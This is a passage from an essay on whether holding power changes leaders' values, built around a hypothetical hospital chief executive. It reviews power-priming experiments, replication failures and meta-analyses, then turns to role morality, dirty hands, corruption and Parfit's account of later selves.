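A board could therefore cause the conduct it fears. If it threatened to dismiss the chief executive whenever she missed a monthly target, she might at first prioritise a patient who was about to reach 18 weeks, and later one whose spouse was on the board. But leaving her unsupervised would also be a mistake, because Guinote finds that accountability reduces the abuse of power. A more sensible board would give her a secure contract for several years and ask ward managers each month, in confidence, how her decisions had affected their patients.

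It could also watch what she does once she has met the target. Slabu and Guinote found that after achieving a goal, powerful people put it out of their minds more readily than powerless people do. She should then be free to ask what else patients need, if she saw the 18-week limit as a means to better care. If she immediately announces a 16-week limit without asking whether patients would benefit, the target has probably become her goal.

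## How far experiments on power can settle the question

Researchers study the effects of power in three ways. Some use power priming, usually by asking people to write about a time when they had power over somebody. Some make people managers or judges for an hour in a laboratory. Others study people who hold real office. To support the view that leaders change because their job requires it, an experiment must give people a job to do.

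Priming experiments make participants feel powerful without giving them a leader's responsibilities. Someone who has just written about captaining a school team has no staff to manage and no queue of requests. If she then decides faster or takes less notice of other people, she can't be adapting to the demands of a job. A chief executive's workload may therefore not fully explain how she changed, if merely feeling powerful changes people.

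The finance director could reply that people carry over habits from real jobs. A driver in the passenger seat may press her foot to the floor when the car in front brakes. This is useless, but it doesn't mean she learned to drive badly. Likewise, people who have been in charge may have learned to connect power with action, as Galinsky and colleagues suggest, and writing about the experience may bring the habit back. If so, priming should affect experienced managers more than students who have never managed anyone. This reply wouldn't completely clear the chief executive, since a boss can also learn that nobody complains when she is curt.

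Laboratory roles come closer to a job. Overbeck and Park gave their judges a court to run and e-mails to answer, but no one outside the laboratory depended on the outcome. Real leadership positions have all the demands of a job, but power, workload, pay and the board's expectations arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. The people who get such positions may also have differed from others beforehand.

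### Does priming work?

Priming experiments can help settle the question only if priming has an effect. In 2012, Burgmer and Englich reported that people who had recalled having power were much better at golf and darts. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* (2015), Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues repeated the golf experiment twice. In the first, 73 students wrote for three minutes, either about having power over someone or about an encounter from the day before, and then took eight putts. Those who had written about power holed 4.25 on average, and the others 4.05. In the second, with 70 students putting from twice the distance, the averages were 2.31 and 1.71. Either difference could be due to chance.

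In the original golf experiment, the gap between the groups was 0.71 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average). Cusack and colleagues found a gap of 0.09 across their own golf experiments and two online tests in which people traced a mirror image, with 603 people in all. Adding Burgmer and Englich's results raised the gap to 0.19, so power may still help a little.

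The golf research used the same power-recall task that Galinsky and colleagues used before they tested people with a fan and a common fund, although skill at golf isn't one of the three changes in leaders. The task doesn't always make people feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, by Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell, reports three preregistered studies. In the first two, priming did not reliably change how powerful people felt. A revised task did in the third, but it had no detectable effect on how much people worried about their reputation.

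Priming can also have the opposite effect from what researchers expect. In an experiment in *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements*, people primed with high power reacted to a signal more slowly than those primed with low power. The high-power group may have been less motivated or paid less attention, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that feeling powerful generally speeds people up.

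Doubts about priming extend well beyond studies of power. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of experiments in which a small cue supposedly changed what people thought or did. One of the original experiments had found that people did better at trivia after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. Of the 18 replications whose team included one of the original researchers, 12 succeeded, and the average effect was 0.40 standard deviations. None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was almost exactly zero.

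Some defenders of priming say that a failed replication proves little, because priming depends on details of the setting that nobody fully understands. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that a finding remains in doubt if other teams can't reproduce it. This seems right for the dispute about the chief executive, because an effect that disappears when a different researcher runs the session is a poor explanation for two years of conduct in a hospital. But writing about an episode from one's own life is a stronger prompt than a word or two about professors, so the average effect of zero may not apply to it.

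Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017, including Galinsky) offer a more specific defence in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. They suggest that someone who struggles to remember having power may conclude that she doesn't have much. In one of their four online experiments, 146 Americans recalled having or lacking power, then imagined that their landlord wanted them out and said how soon they would go, from 1 (today) to 10 (in four months). Recalling power made no overall difference. But it raised the average answer by 1.65 points among people who found the memory easy to retrieve, and lowered it by 1.05 among those who found it hard, although the drop could be chance. The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked 100 people whether it was acceptable to break the speed limit when late for an appointment.

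In these experiments, people rated how easy the memory was to recall after answering the main question, so their answers may have influenced the ratings. The fourth experiment avoided this problem by asking 202 people to recall either two episodes, which is easy, or eight, which is hard. The effect of power again depended on ease, but the researchers measured only how confident people felt, not what they did. The defence would explain the failures by independent teams only if those teams' participants had more trouble remembering. Researchers could check this by asking participants how easy remembering was before measuring anything else.

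Lammers and colleagues acknowledge that the people who easily remembered having power may have held more powerful positions in life. That would fit the finance director's view, because a habit learned in real jobs should be strongest in people who have had such jobs. But it would also fit the surgeon's view, because the surgeon could say that those jobs had already changed the people who held them.

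### What the pooled results add

The largest collection of evidence is more favourable to the idea that power changes people. In *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) pooled 1,712 results from 813 samples totalling 269,534 participants. They conclude that the evidence supports Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's approach-inhibition theory well, and that power is more closely linked to pursuing rewards than to being less cautious.

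A meta-analysis can't make up for failed replications, because it inherits the biases of the studies in it. Mac Giolla and colleagues give the example of a large 2023 meta-analysis of social priming by Dai and colleagues. It concluded that the effect was real and robust, even after corrections for bias, yet the independent replications found no effect.

A smaller meta-analysis, Wei and Jiao's *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (2025), combined 154 papers on power and behaviour. It separated the power people hold, such as rank or a chief executive's authority, from the power they feel they have. It also separated approach behaviour from inhibition behaviour, such as holding back or deferring to others. The table shows the correlations between power and behaviour, corrected for measurement error.

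| Type of power | Approach behaviour | Inhibition behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Held power | 0.09 (39 samples) | 0.09 (5 samples) |
| Felt power | 0.23 (154 samples) | −0.16 (63 samples) |

In Wei and Jiao's analysis, felt power accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in approach behaviour, and held power for less than 1 per cent. So we can predict very little about how boldly somebody acts from knowing that she runs a hospital group. We should therefore be cautious about applying laboratory findings directly to leaders, because Wei and Jiao counted both priming and role-playing experiments as measuring the effects of felt power.

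People who held more power also showed slightly more inhibition, whereas the theory predicts less. The duties of office might make people careful, as the finance director would expect. But this result comes from only five samples, and Wei and Jiao calculate that 15 unpublished studies with no effect would be enough to undo it. They found little sign of publication bias in most of their other results.

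Neither correlation shows whether power makes people better or worse. Wei and Jiao count speaking up and sharing knowledge as approach behaviour, along with lying and corruption, and they count helping others as inhibition behaviour, along with sullen silence. Power had nearly the same correlation with the acceptable kinds of approach (0.21) as with the harmful kinds (0.19). The theory would be supported if a chief executive started to challenge the board on behalf of nurses, and also if she started to falsify her expenses.

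### Acting on feeling

Sabey and colleagues also examined how power leads to action. They found that it works mostly through emotion, but also through attention and thinking. According to *Why power makes people bolder*, an article by the W. P. Carey School of Business, where Sabey teaches, people with power tended to feel more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without it felt more fear and distress. Guinote had described the evidence on power and mood as mixed, so their conclusion is stronger than hers.

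The idea that power changes leaders through their feelings fits poorly with the idea that they deliberately adapt to their role. In the finance director's account, the chief executive works out that 300 people need answers and decides to give each request less time. She would do that whether she was cheerful or miserable. But if she decides quickly because she feels confident and unafraid, she will probably also do so when the job requires patience.

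But the finding doesn't refute role adaptation. A leader's conduct can change in ways that serve her unchanged values without her planning it, and emotions often respond to real features of a job, such as having less to fear from an unpopular decision. In the theory, "thinking" refers only to whether thought is automatic or controlled, not to whether people believe their job requires quick decisions. Emotion could matter more than either style of thinking and still matter less than that belief. It is also unclear whether the emotion comes before the behavior, since people who act boldly and get what they want may feel happier as a result.

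Acting on feeling does not amount to corruption either. *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025) reports an experiment with 199 people in which those given power felt more grateful than those without it, and their gratitude made them more willing to return help. Like Guinote and Chen, Sabey thinks power strengthens whatever people would do anyway, and he compares it to caffeine. He links power to helping and speaking up, but also to aggression and sexual harassment. If he is right, a hospital group should be especially careful about whom it appoints.

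Making people feel more powerful doesn't reliably change what they do. Medical Xpress (2022) describes a meta-analysis of experiments in which people stood upright or in expansive "power poses". Participants consistently reported feeling more powerful, but the effects on their behaviour were less reliable and raised more concern about publication bias.

### Power and helping others

If power made people care less about others, it should make them less helpful. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, analysed experiments that gave people power, or a feeling of it, and then measured helping, donating, cooperating and similar behaviour. Their three-level method allowed for several results coming from the same study. Assigning people to powerful roles lowered helpfulness by 0.10 standard deviations, and asking them to recall power lowered it by 0.03. Neither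 effect was distinguishable from zero, and the two did not reliably differ. Laboratory roles may therefore add little to a feeling of power, perhaps because they come with few duties.

The effect of power seemed to depend much more on whether participants were being watched. Power made them 0.75 standard deviations more helpful when others could see what they did and 0.37 standard deviations less helpful when nobody could, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance.

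He should not rely on the size of that gap, though. The first figure comes from only ten results, and four of them seem to come from two experiments. The group sizes and proportions of women are identical, so Zhu and colleagues seem to have counted each experiment twice, once from an unpublished work and once from a published one. Their list also includes negative effects whose likely range is entirely positive, so some results may have the wrong sign.

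More direct evidence on private generosity points the other way. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) separates power from status, the respect a person gets from others. To rule out showing off, it examined kinds of help that would not improve the helper's standing. In one study, 150 people played a game in which one player anonymously divides a sum and the other has to accept it. Those who felt more powerful gave more, while those who felt they had higher status gave less. In another study, of 1,135 people, those with higher status on Twitter took longer to speak up for others. But the link between feeling powerful and giving doesn't show that power made anyone generous, because generous people may also feel more in control of their lives.

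The effect of power can also depend on status. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* reports an experiment in which researchers varied the two separately among 142 people. Lacking status made powerful people less helpful, but had no such effect on people without power. Doctors who become managers may have power but little status, since their former colleagues may obey them without respecting them. If the chief executive became less helpful after the surgeons started calling her a mouthpiece for the board, taking away some of her authority might be the wrong remedy.

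### A design that could separate the explanations

Researchers could vary power and the demands of a role in the same way. Suppose a hospital group has 200 qualified candidates for 100 management posts, all with the same authority, and fills them by drawing lots. Half of the new managers get a deputy to handle routine requests, and the other half handle every request themselves. The candidates who miss out keep their old jobs, but half of them also get a long queue of requests to assess, with somebody else making the final decision. The table shows which groups should start to decide faster and learn less about individual staff.

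| Group of 50 | If the workload causes the change | If power causes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted, full queue | Changes | Changes |
| Promoted, deputy takes routine requests | Little change | Changes |
| Not promoted, long queue | Changes | Little change |
| Not promoted, old job | Little change | Little change |

Comparing ordinary managers with ordinary staff can't settle the dispute, because these groups, in the first and last rows, differ in both power and workload. Only the two middle groups can separate the effects of power from those of workload. If both middle groups changed, power and workload would each be part of the explanation.

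Laboratory experiments have already used parts of this design. Joshi and Fast varied power separately from the demands of a manager's job. Overbeck and Park increased a role's demands, but gave only the powerful participants a court to run. Neither experiment included people with a heavy workload and no power, who would best test the finance director's explanation.

Researchers should also observe the managers where they have no authority, such as on a parents' committee that somebody else chairs. A manager who cuts people short at work because of her queue has no reason to do it there. Galinsky and colleagues did something similar when they measured how managers of a Lego project played blackjack. A useful refinement is to measure risk-taking by choices that affect people's pay as well as by what they say about themselves. Khademi (2020) did this in *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand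 Effects*, an online study of 1,632 people that compared priming with real control over resources. People who have guessed what an experimenter wants can easily describe themselves as bold, but they are less likely to risk their own money to please her.

Laboratory experiments don't last long enough for values to change gradually. In the hospital group, researchers could observe all 200 candidates for six months before the draw, during the two years the chosen managers serve, and for a year after they step down. Before the draw, the researchers would have to observe conduct that the candidates didn't expect to affect their chances. Otherwise, the job might appear to have corrupted someone who had been kind only to get on the list.

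Observing managers for a year after they leave office would help most in identifying the learned habits that make priming so hard to interpret. A former manager who is back on the ward with ten colleagues and plenty of time might still interrupt them after a minute. If this is only a habit, it should fade over the year. If she keeps interrupting and sees nothing wrong with it, the job has probably changed what she cares about, provided that she behaved differently before the draw and that the candidates who missed out did not change in the same way.

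Few hospitals would choose managers by lot. Researchers could more realistically compare candidates who narrowly won a post with those who narrowly missed it, and use existing differences in workload between departments. This would be less conclusive than random assignment, because a selection panel may notice ambition that researchers can't measure, and the busiest departments may attract a particular kind of manager.

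## When a role justifies a change in conduct

Suppose a hospital group did choose its managers by lot, and found that a heavy workload alone made them decide faster and learn less about their staff. The finance director could then explain the chief executive's conduct, but he would still have to justify it. Similarly, a monthly quota may explain why a debt collector starts threatening people, but it doesn't make the threats acceptable.

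The finance director could turn to role morality, the part of ethics that deals with how people's positions change what they may or must do. His argument would have two premises and a conclusion:

1. The chief executive's role serves a legitimate purpose.
2. That purpose requires her to act differently from the way she acted on the ward.
3. She may therefore act that way, even where a private person may not.

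### Is the purpose legitimate?

A role can have clear rules and a long history without being any good. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) defends what he calls practice positivism, the view that the rules of a role are what they are, not what they morally ought to be. A job description therefore shows what an employer expects of the chief executive, but not whether the employer ought to expect it. In *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, Nagel points out that joining the Mafia does not give a hit man a duty to kill gamblers who can't pay their debts.

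Treating the sick is a legitimate purpose, but the legitimacy of a job that serves it often depends on other jobs. Nagel describes an ethical division of labour, in which different officials look after different parts of public morality. A legislature can concentrate on results, for instance, partly because the courts protect people's rights against it. Similarly, the chief executive can concentrate on waiting times if somebody else has the authority to act on complaints about care. If she closes the complaints office to save money, her narrow focus becomes harder to defend, even though her job description hasn't changed.

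### Does the purpose require the change?

Nagel thinks public office calls for more concern with results and stricter impartiality than private life does. A private person may spend her evenings helping only her friends, but an official who used her powers that way would wrong the people she passed over. He adds that everyone has limited time, power and energy, and that each obligation reserves some of these for a special purpose.

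These points could support all three changes. The chief executive has less time for each person and more reason to avoid favouritism, which could justify knowing individual staff less well. Her responsibility for results could justify quick decisions and a strong focus on goals.

But an employer can require things that the purpose of a job does not. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, describes a financial adviser whose employer requires putting clients into high-risk investments to pass probation, though giving good financial advice doesn't require it. Likewise, the finance director can't justify the chief executive's change in conduct just by showing that the board wants every staffing request answered within a day. He also needs to show that patients or staff would be worse off if she took longer. If they wouldn't be, she ought to ask the board to change the rule,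 and she has a better chance of succeeding than an adviser on probation.

The chief executive might say that she has to please the board because she can't help anyone if she loses her job. *Politics and Moral Character* accepts a similar point about politicians. It treats trying to stay in office as part of politics anywhere, but adds that some ways of staying there defeat the purposes of the methods by which people gain office. A board chooses a chief executive so that it can judge her work and replace her if necessary. She may reasonably spend an afternoon preparing for its meeting, but hiding the infection figures until it has renewed her contract defeats the point of letting it choose.

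The finance director could also argue that she can safely neglect some concerns because other people will speak up for them. She presses for savings, the nurses' union presses for more staff, and the hospital, she would say, ends up with a sensible balance. Applbaum finds arguments like this in defences of courts, markets and elections. He objects that somebody has to show how the competing efforts add up to a good result. If the union can only ask while the chief executive can give orders, savings will usually win. Even a real balance wouldn't by itself make it acceptable for either side to deceive the other to maintain it, because an arrangement can be good for a hospital without justifying everything people do within it.

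### May she do what a private person may not?

The strongest support for the finance director's conclusion comes from cases where almost everyone accepts that officials may do more than private people. Nagel describes a man with an income of $2,000 a year who takes the wallet of a man with an income of $100,000 at gunpoint. He compares this with a government that taxes the richer man to pay for the poorer man's food and health care. Both use the threat of force to move money from rich to poor, but only the first is robbery. In Nagel's view, taxation is acceptable because it is imposed impersonally, and within proper limits, by an institution designed to produce such results. Similarly, a chief executive can move a nurse to another ward against his wishes, but the nurse's neighbour could not.

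Nagel argues that the same basic moral constraints apply directly to institutions and to private individuals, but give different results because institutions serve many people and have no private lives to protect. Some constraints hold in every office. For instance, no good result could justify an official in ordering a massacre.

Nagel also explains why leaders overlook these limits. People expect officials not to enrich themselves, and an official who takes no bribes can seem beyond reproach in everything else. The chief executive files honest expense claims, but she could still mistreat nurses. She could also have a personal stake in decisions she describes in the impersonal language of office, since he regards exercising power as a rich source of purely personal pleasure. The surgeon could therefore accept that she may overrule doctors and still worry that she enjoys it.

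Applbaum is more sceptical than Nagel. He argues that roles ordinarily cannot create permission to do what would otherwise be wrong. He imagines two countries. In Badland, people cheat and manipulate one another for their own advantage. In Roland, they do the same things, but each acts on behalf of a client and takes pride in doing a professional duty. The victims in Roland are no better off, so acting for somebody else, or for a hospital, does not by itself make harming people acceptable.

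Calling the conduct by another name doesn't justify it either. A lawyer who deliberately leads a jury to believe something false may call this zealous advocacy, but he is still deceiving them. A chief executive who "releases efficiencies" on a ward may also be breaking a promise to its nurses. Applbaum argues that someone in a role may harm people only for reasons that each of them could accept if they were reasonable.

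This is a demanding standard, and Applbaum acknowledges that he assumes it rather than defends it. Someone who thinks only the total of benefits and burdens matters morally would approve of a savings plan that did 100 units of good to patients and 60 units of harm to nurses. Applbaum would also ask how the chief executive could justify the plan to the nurse who bore most of the harm. The chief executive might have a good answer if every other plan would have harmed someone more, but not if she could easily have spread the burden across several wards.

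On the voluntarist view, people have the duties of a role because they accepted it. Michael Hardimon criticised this view in "Role Obligations" (1994). According to *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), a reply that defends a version of voluntarism, he thought the view distorted these duties and left out something vital even when people took them on by contract. The dispute matters when the chief executive's contract doesn't cover something, such as consulting nurses about a closure. She may have no duty as chief executive to consult them if her duties come only from what she agreed to, but she may have one if her duties come from the role itself.

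Neither side's view would permit her to harm the nurses, though. The nurses took no part in her agreement with the board, and Applbaum argues that a promise to wrong another person has no moral force.

### The executioner of Paris

Applbaum's main example is Charles-Henri Sanson, whom Louis XVI appointed executioner of Paris. He served the monarchy for decades, executed the king after the Revolution, and then worked for one revolutionary authority after another. He often executed people who had previously given him orders. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes for philosophy students, *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”*, say that nobody ever threatened him with prosecution for his work.

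The notes summarise a debate that Applbaum constructed between Sanson and a critic called Mercier. Sanson argues that the rule of law depends on executioners leaving the verdict to the court. If he refused to execute people he thought innocent, every execution he did carry out would express his personal judgement, and he would become a hired assassin. He also claims that his work prevents mobs from taking revenge, and says he would resign if the state became so unstable that executions no longer kept order. Mercier replies that he is only asking Sanson to refuse some of the killings the court orders, not to kill anyone it has spared. He adds that if a good executioner has to be a bad man, it is immoral to be a good executioner.

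Sanson's argument has some force when the courts are decent. A bailiff who enforced only the judgments he agreed with would make the courts pointless. But the argument is much weaker when tribunals condemn whoever lost the latest struggle for power. Doing the same job in the same way for every regime was consistent, but it doesn't justify what he did. Sanson says he has to judge whether his role is worthwhile, but not each act it requires. Yet he could hardly know whether the role still served order and justice without looking at whom he was executing.

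The chief executive could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If she carried out one board's plan to expand the children's wards and the next board's plan to close them, she could truthfully say she had served both boards loyally. The surgeon could still ask whether she should have refused either plan.

MIT OpenCourseWare also explains how Applbaum distinguishes Sanson from Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer whose trial Hannah Arendt described. Arendt thought Eichmann's official language was closely connected to his inability to think from anyone else's standpoint. Sanson knew he was killing people, and his notoriety forced him to explain himself. Most leaders do nothing comparable, but the contrast is relevant to how they talk about their work. A chief executive who has to tell a porter of 20 years' service that he is losing his job will find it harder to overlook what she is doing than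 one who approves a "capacity adjustment".

### Dirty hands

Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, thinks a leader's conduct can be both justified and wrong, a possibility the argument so far has left out. He imagines a politician who comes to power promising to end a colonial war and who has always condemned torture. Bombs that rebels have hidden in apartment buildings will go off within 24 hours, and the politician orders the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where they are. Walzer thinks the politician may have done what he ought to do, but has also committed a moral crime and should regard himself as guilty. Walzer calls this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

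Utilitarians judge conduct by its consequences. Some would reply that the politician should consider each decision on its own merits, and that he can't be guilty if he conscientiously chose the best option. Others would say that moral rules are useful guidelines, so breaking one for a good enough reason isn't wrong. Walzer answers that people who break a moral rule for good reasons usually make excuses as well as justifying themselves, as when someone who says he had to be cruel to be kind admits that he was cruel.

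Utilitarians can also defend guilt as useful, because it makes people slower to break rules. Walzer doubts that guilt could work this way for long, because a politician who believed that he had done nothing wrong, and that guilt was merely useful, would probably stop feeling guilty.

Walzer does not think guilt is always appropriate. Some firing squads include rifles loaded with blanks, so nobody knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, this spares the men unnecessary guilt. But if a man took part believing the prisoner was innocent, and the blanks put his mind at rest, he can't have taken that belief seriously. A chief executive might get similar comfort from a consultant's report that recommends closing a ward. She would be entitled to it if the closure wronged nobody, but not if she had promised the nurses a month earlier that their jobs were safe.

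Most of her decisions don't give her dirty hands. If two wards need the only available nurse and she chooses fairly between them, the ward that goes without suffers a loss but isn't wronged. She may regret the decision without being guilty. But if she breaks her promise to the nurses to keep the whole hospital open, she may be justified and still owe them something. Recognizing this would distinguish her from a leader who thinks the hospital's needs cancel the promise.

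The surgeon might therefore look for guilt as evidence that the chief executive's values haven't changed, but guilt is easy to fake. Walzer distrusts leaders who talk about how painful their hard decisions were, because they decide for themselves how much to suffer. He would prefer a visible penance with a definite end, although he admits that there is usually nobody to impose one. *Dirty Virtue* adds that the guilt Walzer values may damage a politician's character and practical reasoning more than he acknowledges. For example, a chief executive who felt guilty about the nurses might start to avoid them.

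Her actions toward the nurses are better evidence than her feelings. Walzer mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. The chief executive could admit that she broke her promise, explain why, and pay for the nurses' retraining. An ambitious leader might do all this to protect her reputation, but it would demand more of her than looking sad.

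### Mandates and benefactors

Ceva and Ferretti (2023), in their *Introduction* to a symposium on their book about political corruption, say that officials act corruptly when they use their office's power to pursue an agenda whose rationale they can't justify under its mandate. Even a good decision can therefore be corrupt. Suppose the chief executive appoints the best-qualified candidate to run a ward, but only because he owes her money and will now be able to repay it. The appointment is corrupt because collecting her debts is not part of her mandate.

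*Duty of Office Accountability and Democratic Power*, a commentary on the book, describes a duty of officeholders always to be able to account for their conduct to one another. Bird (2023), in *Passive Corruption*, objects that too much of this accountability can also corrupt people, typically when different institutions come into conflict. For example, a doctor who became a manager might explain every decision perfectly to the finance department while forgetting what she still owed patients as a doctor.

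In Dennis Thompson's *Two Concepts of Corruption*, individual corruption involves a favour given in exchange for a benefit that does not serve the institution. In institutional corruption, the benefit does help the institution do its work, but the institution systematically does something for the benefactor in return, under conditions that tend to undermine the procedures supporting its main purposes. Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, adds that this doesn't require anyone to have corrupt motives. A hospital could become corrupt in this way even if everyone involved was sincerely trying to raise money for patients.

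The table applies both accounts to the three changes in leaders.

| Change in the chief executive | Corrupt for Ceva and Ferretti if, for example | Institutional corruption for Thompson if, for example |
|---|---|---|
| She knows staff less well as individuals | She avoids them so that she won't hear criticism | Benefactors' favourites get the attention that a fair staff review would give to others |
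| She decides faster | She skips the evidence to look decisive | Benefactors' requests regularly bypass safety checks |
| She concentrates on goals | She pursues the waiting-time target to win a bonus, at patients' expense | A company's grants steer the group away from choosing patients by need |

All three changes are innocent on Ceva and Ferretti's account if the chief executive's reasons fit her mandate. Thompson's account does not cover most of them unless a benefactor is involved. She would not be corrupt on either account for privately despising her staff if it made no difference to how she used her office, although the surgeon would probably think the job had corrupted her. The accounts are therefore more useful for judging how she uses her power than how her values have changed.

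### The role test

The objections to the finance director's argument suggest four conditions that a change in a leader's conduct has to meet before her role can justify it:

1. The purpose of the role is legitimate, as well as clear and established.
2. The change is needed for that purpose, not just for the leader's career or her employer's convenience.
3. No less harmful means would do.
4. The leader could honestly give her reasons to the people affected, and they could reasonably accept them.

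The third condition is needed because even a justified wrong, such as breaking the promise to the nurses, should be no greater than necessary. The fourth combines Applbaum's standard with the duty to explain oneself that Ceva and Ferretti describe, but extends that duty beyond other officials to anyone the change affects. The fourth condition doesn't require everyone to agree, since a ward manager who loses a fair contest for a nurse may stay angry and still have no reasonable objection.

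The test assesses conduct, so it doesn't prove whether power has corrupted a leader's values. She might pass it by doing the right thing for a bad reason, or fail it because she is honestly mistaken about what the role requires.

The role justifies only some of the chief executive's conduct. She cannot know 300 people well, but if team leaders review everyone each week, she is looking after them in a way that does less harm than ignoring them, and she could explain this to a nurse she has never met. Without such an arrangement, lack of time would excuse her for not knowing the nurse, but not for leaving the nurse with nobody to turn to. Her five-minute decisions are justified if others are waiting, unless she could have let ward managers settle the small requests.

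Her focus on targets is harder to defend. If she gave Friday's free operating slot to the patient nearing the 18-week limit, she would have to tell the patient in severe pain, who had already passed the limit, that operating on him would no longer help her figures. He couldn't reasonably accept that. She might say instead that the hospital had promised everyone an operation within 18 weeks, but he could reply that it had already broken that promise to him.

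### Complaints and donors

Suppose the chief executive receives 40 complaints from staff and five requests from donors every month. She answers the donors within a day and never reads the complaints. The surgeon sees this as proof that she cares only about people who are useful to her. The finance director says the donors give £3 million a year, which pays for a children's ward.

Raising money to treat children is a legitimate purpose, and answering donors promptly may well be necessary for it, but ignoring the complaints isn't. If each message takes 20 minutes, answering the donors takes less than two hours a month. Answering all 40 complaints would take more than 13, which the chief executive may not have. A deputy with the authority to act could read them and pass on the three or four that only she can resolve. Those would take her about another hour, so she can't claim that ignoring every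 complaint is the least harmful option.

The chief executive would also struggle to explain her conduct to the people it affects. If a nurse reported a broken alarm and nobody read the report, the honest explanation would be that nurses don't give the hospital money. If a deputy handled complaints, the chief executive could say that somebody reads every one, and that she sees donors herself because they expect to deal with the person in charge. The nurse might still resent the donors' access, but the hospital would fix her alarm.

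Much depends on what the donors ask for. A tour of the children's ward harms nobody. If a donor offers the chief executive a free holiday in return for an earlier operation for his brother, Thompson would call the deal individual corruption. If the donor instead gives money to the hospital, and the hospital regularly moves donors' relatives up the list, the practice fits Thompson's definition of institutional corruption, even if the chief executive gains nothing and thinks only of the children's ward.

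Ceva and Ferretti's account is less definite here, because she could say that paying for the children's ward is part of her mandate. Her colleagues would have to decide whether the mandate lets her raise money by selling places in the queue. That would be a strange reading of a hospital's purpose, but a board short of money might be tempted by it.

Thompson's account also suggests a remedy other than dismissing her. He argues that reformers should look for other ways to meet the institutional needs that the corruption serves. If the children's ward depends on the donors' £3 million, a new chief executive would face the same pressure until the group found the money elsewhere.

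### Leaders who define their own roles

The role test works best when someone other than the leader has decided what the role is for, but powerful people often help decide this. The chief executive may have persuaded the board to make savings its main aim, proposed the rule that every request must be answered within a day, and abolished the deputy's post that would have given her a less harmful option. She may also have appointed the managers who now tell her that her reasons are acceptable. Her conduct could then seem to pass every part of the test because of her earlier decisions.

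Going back to the mandate won't necessarily solve this. Ceva and Ferretti argue in *The Open Texture of Public Institutional Action and Its Corruption* that an institution's purpose is always being worked out, and that no single officeholder can settle what a mandate means. They give the example of a prison, which has to balance correction, rehabilitation and economic efficiency. If a private company takes over its management, efficiency may easily come to outweigh the other aims. They propose that officials keep questioning one another about what they are doing as an institution, supported by outside bodies such as a commission auditing a public hospital.

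But officials don't question one another on equal terms. A ward manager who tells the chief executive that she has misunderstood the hospital's purpose risks more than the chief executive does by disagreeing. Nagel accepts that an institution's moral defects can sometimes reduce an official's responsibility, but he finds this excuse less plausible the more power and independence the official has. A ward manager may be able to blame a bad decision on the savings target, but a chief executive who set that target can't.

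The board could make the test harder to manipulate by judging her changes against the purpose that applied before she had any influence over it. But there can be good reasons to change that purpose. A hospital founded to treat tuberculosis shouldn't refuse cancer patients just because its founders never mentioned them. When she proposes a new purpose, people who don't depend on her for their jobs should decide whether to adopt it. The board would have less to judge her by if her position were new and had no settled mandate, as is the case for people who control advanced AI.

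## Whether the leader's own approval can settle it

When a role is too new to have a standard for judging the leader, or when she wrote its rules herself, we could instead ask whether she would approve of what she has become. But "she" could mean the doctor who took the job, the chief executive she is now, or the person she would be after careful thought. Alternatively, we could ask how much control she had over the way she changed.

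Two invented chief executives, Ruth and Diane, illustrate how much this choice matters. They run similar hospital groups. As ward doctors, both thought a compassionate doctor bends the rules for the person in front of her. In their first months as chief executives, both moved patients up the queue for hip operations when a relative came to plead for them. Two years later, both refuse every such request.

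Ruth stopped because of what she learned about the queue. Her group does ten hip operations each working day. Moving a patient up 40 places saves him four days and makes each of the 40 people he passes wait a tenth of a day longer, also four days in total. Nobody notices a tenth of a day, but a patient whom 50 others overtake waits an extra working week, and Ruth found that the patients who lost most had nobody to plead for them. She had always known that helping one patient meant delaying others, but the people outside her office came to matter more to her, so her values changed as well as her beliefs.

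Diane stopped making exceptions because the pleading bored her, and a rule against them kept people who complained out of her office. Her rule is as good for the queue as Ruth's. But when a relative reports that a patient can no longer walk, that may be a reason to reassess him rather than a plea for a favour. Ruth has arranged for a nurse to hear such reports, and Diane has not.

### Asking the leader she used to be

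In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only he can revoke, with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist. His ideals do fade, and in middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

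Parfit does not say why the ideals fade, though the prospect of owning the estates is an obvious guess. In his 1984 version of the story, quoted in Beck's *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), the young man calls the person he may become his "corrupted later self".

Most people believe that anyone of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him. But if a man asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs, the friend may refuse him later because addiction impairs his judgement. Nothing impairs the middle-aged Russian's judgement, so Parfit needs another explanation of why the wife might still feel bound.

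Parfit compares a person to a nation. England survived the Norman Conquest only in the sense that some of its people and institutions carried on. On his Complex View, a person likewise survives through connections such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which can be strong or weak. When they are weak, we can speak of an earlier self and a later self. The wife may reasonably think that she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists, and that his cynical later self cannot release her from it.

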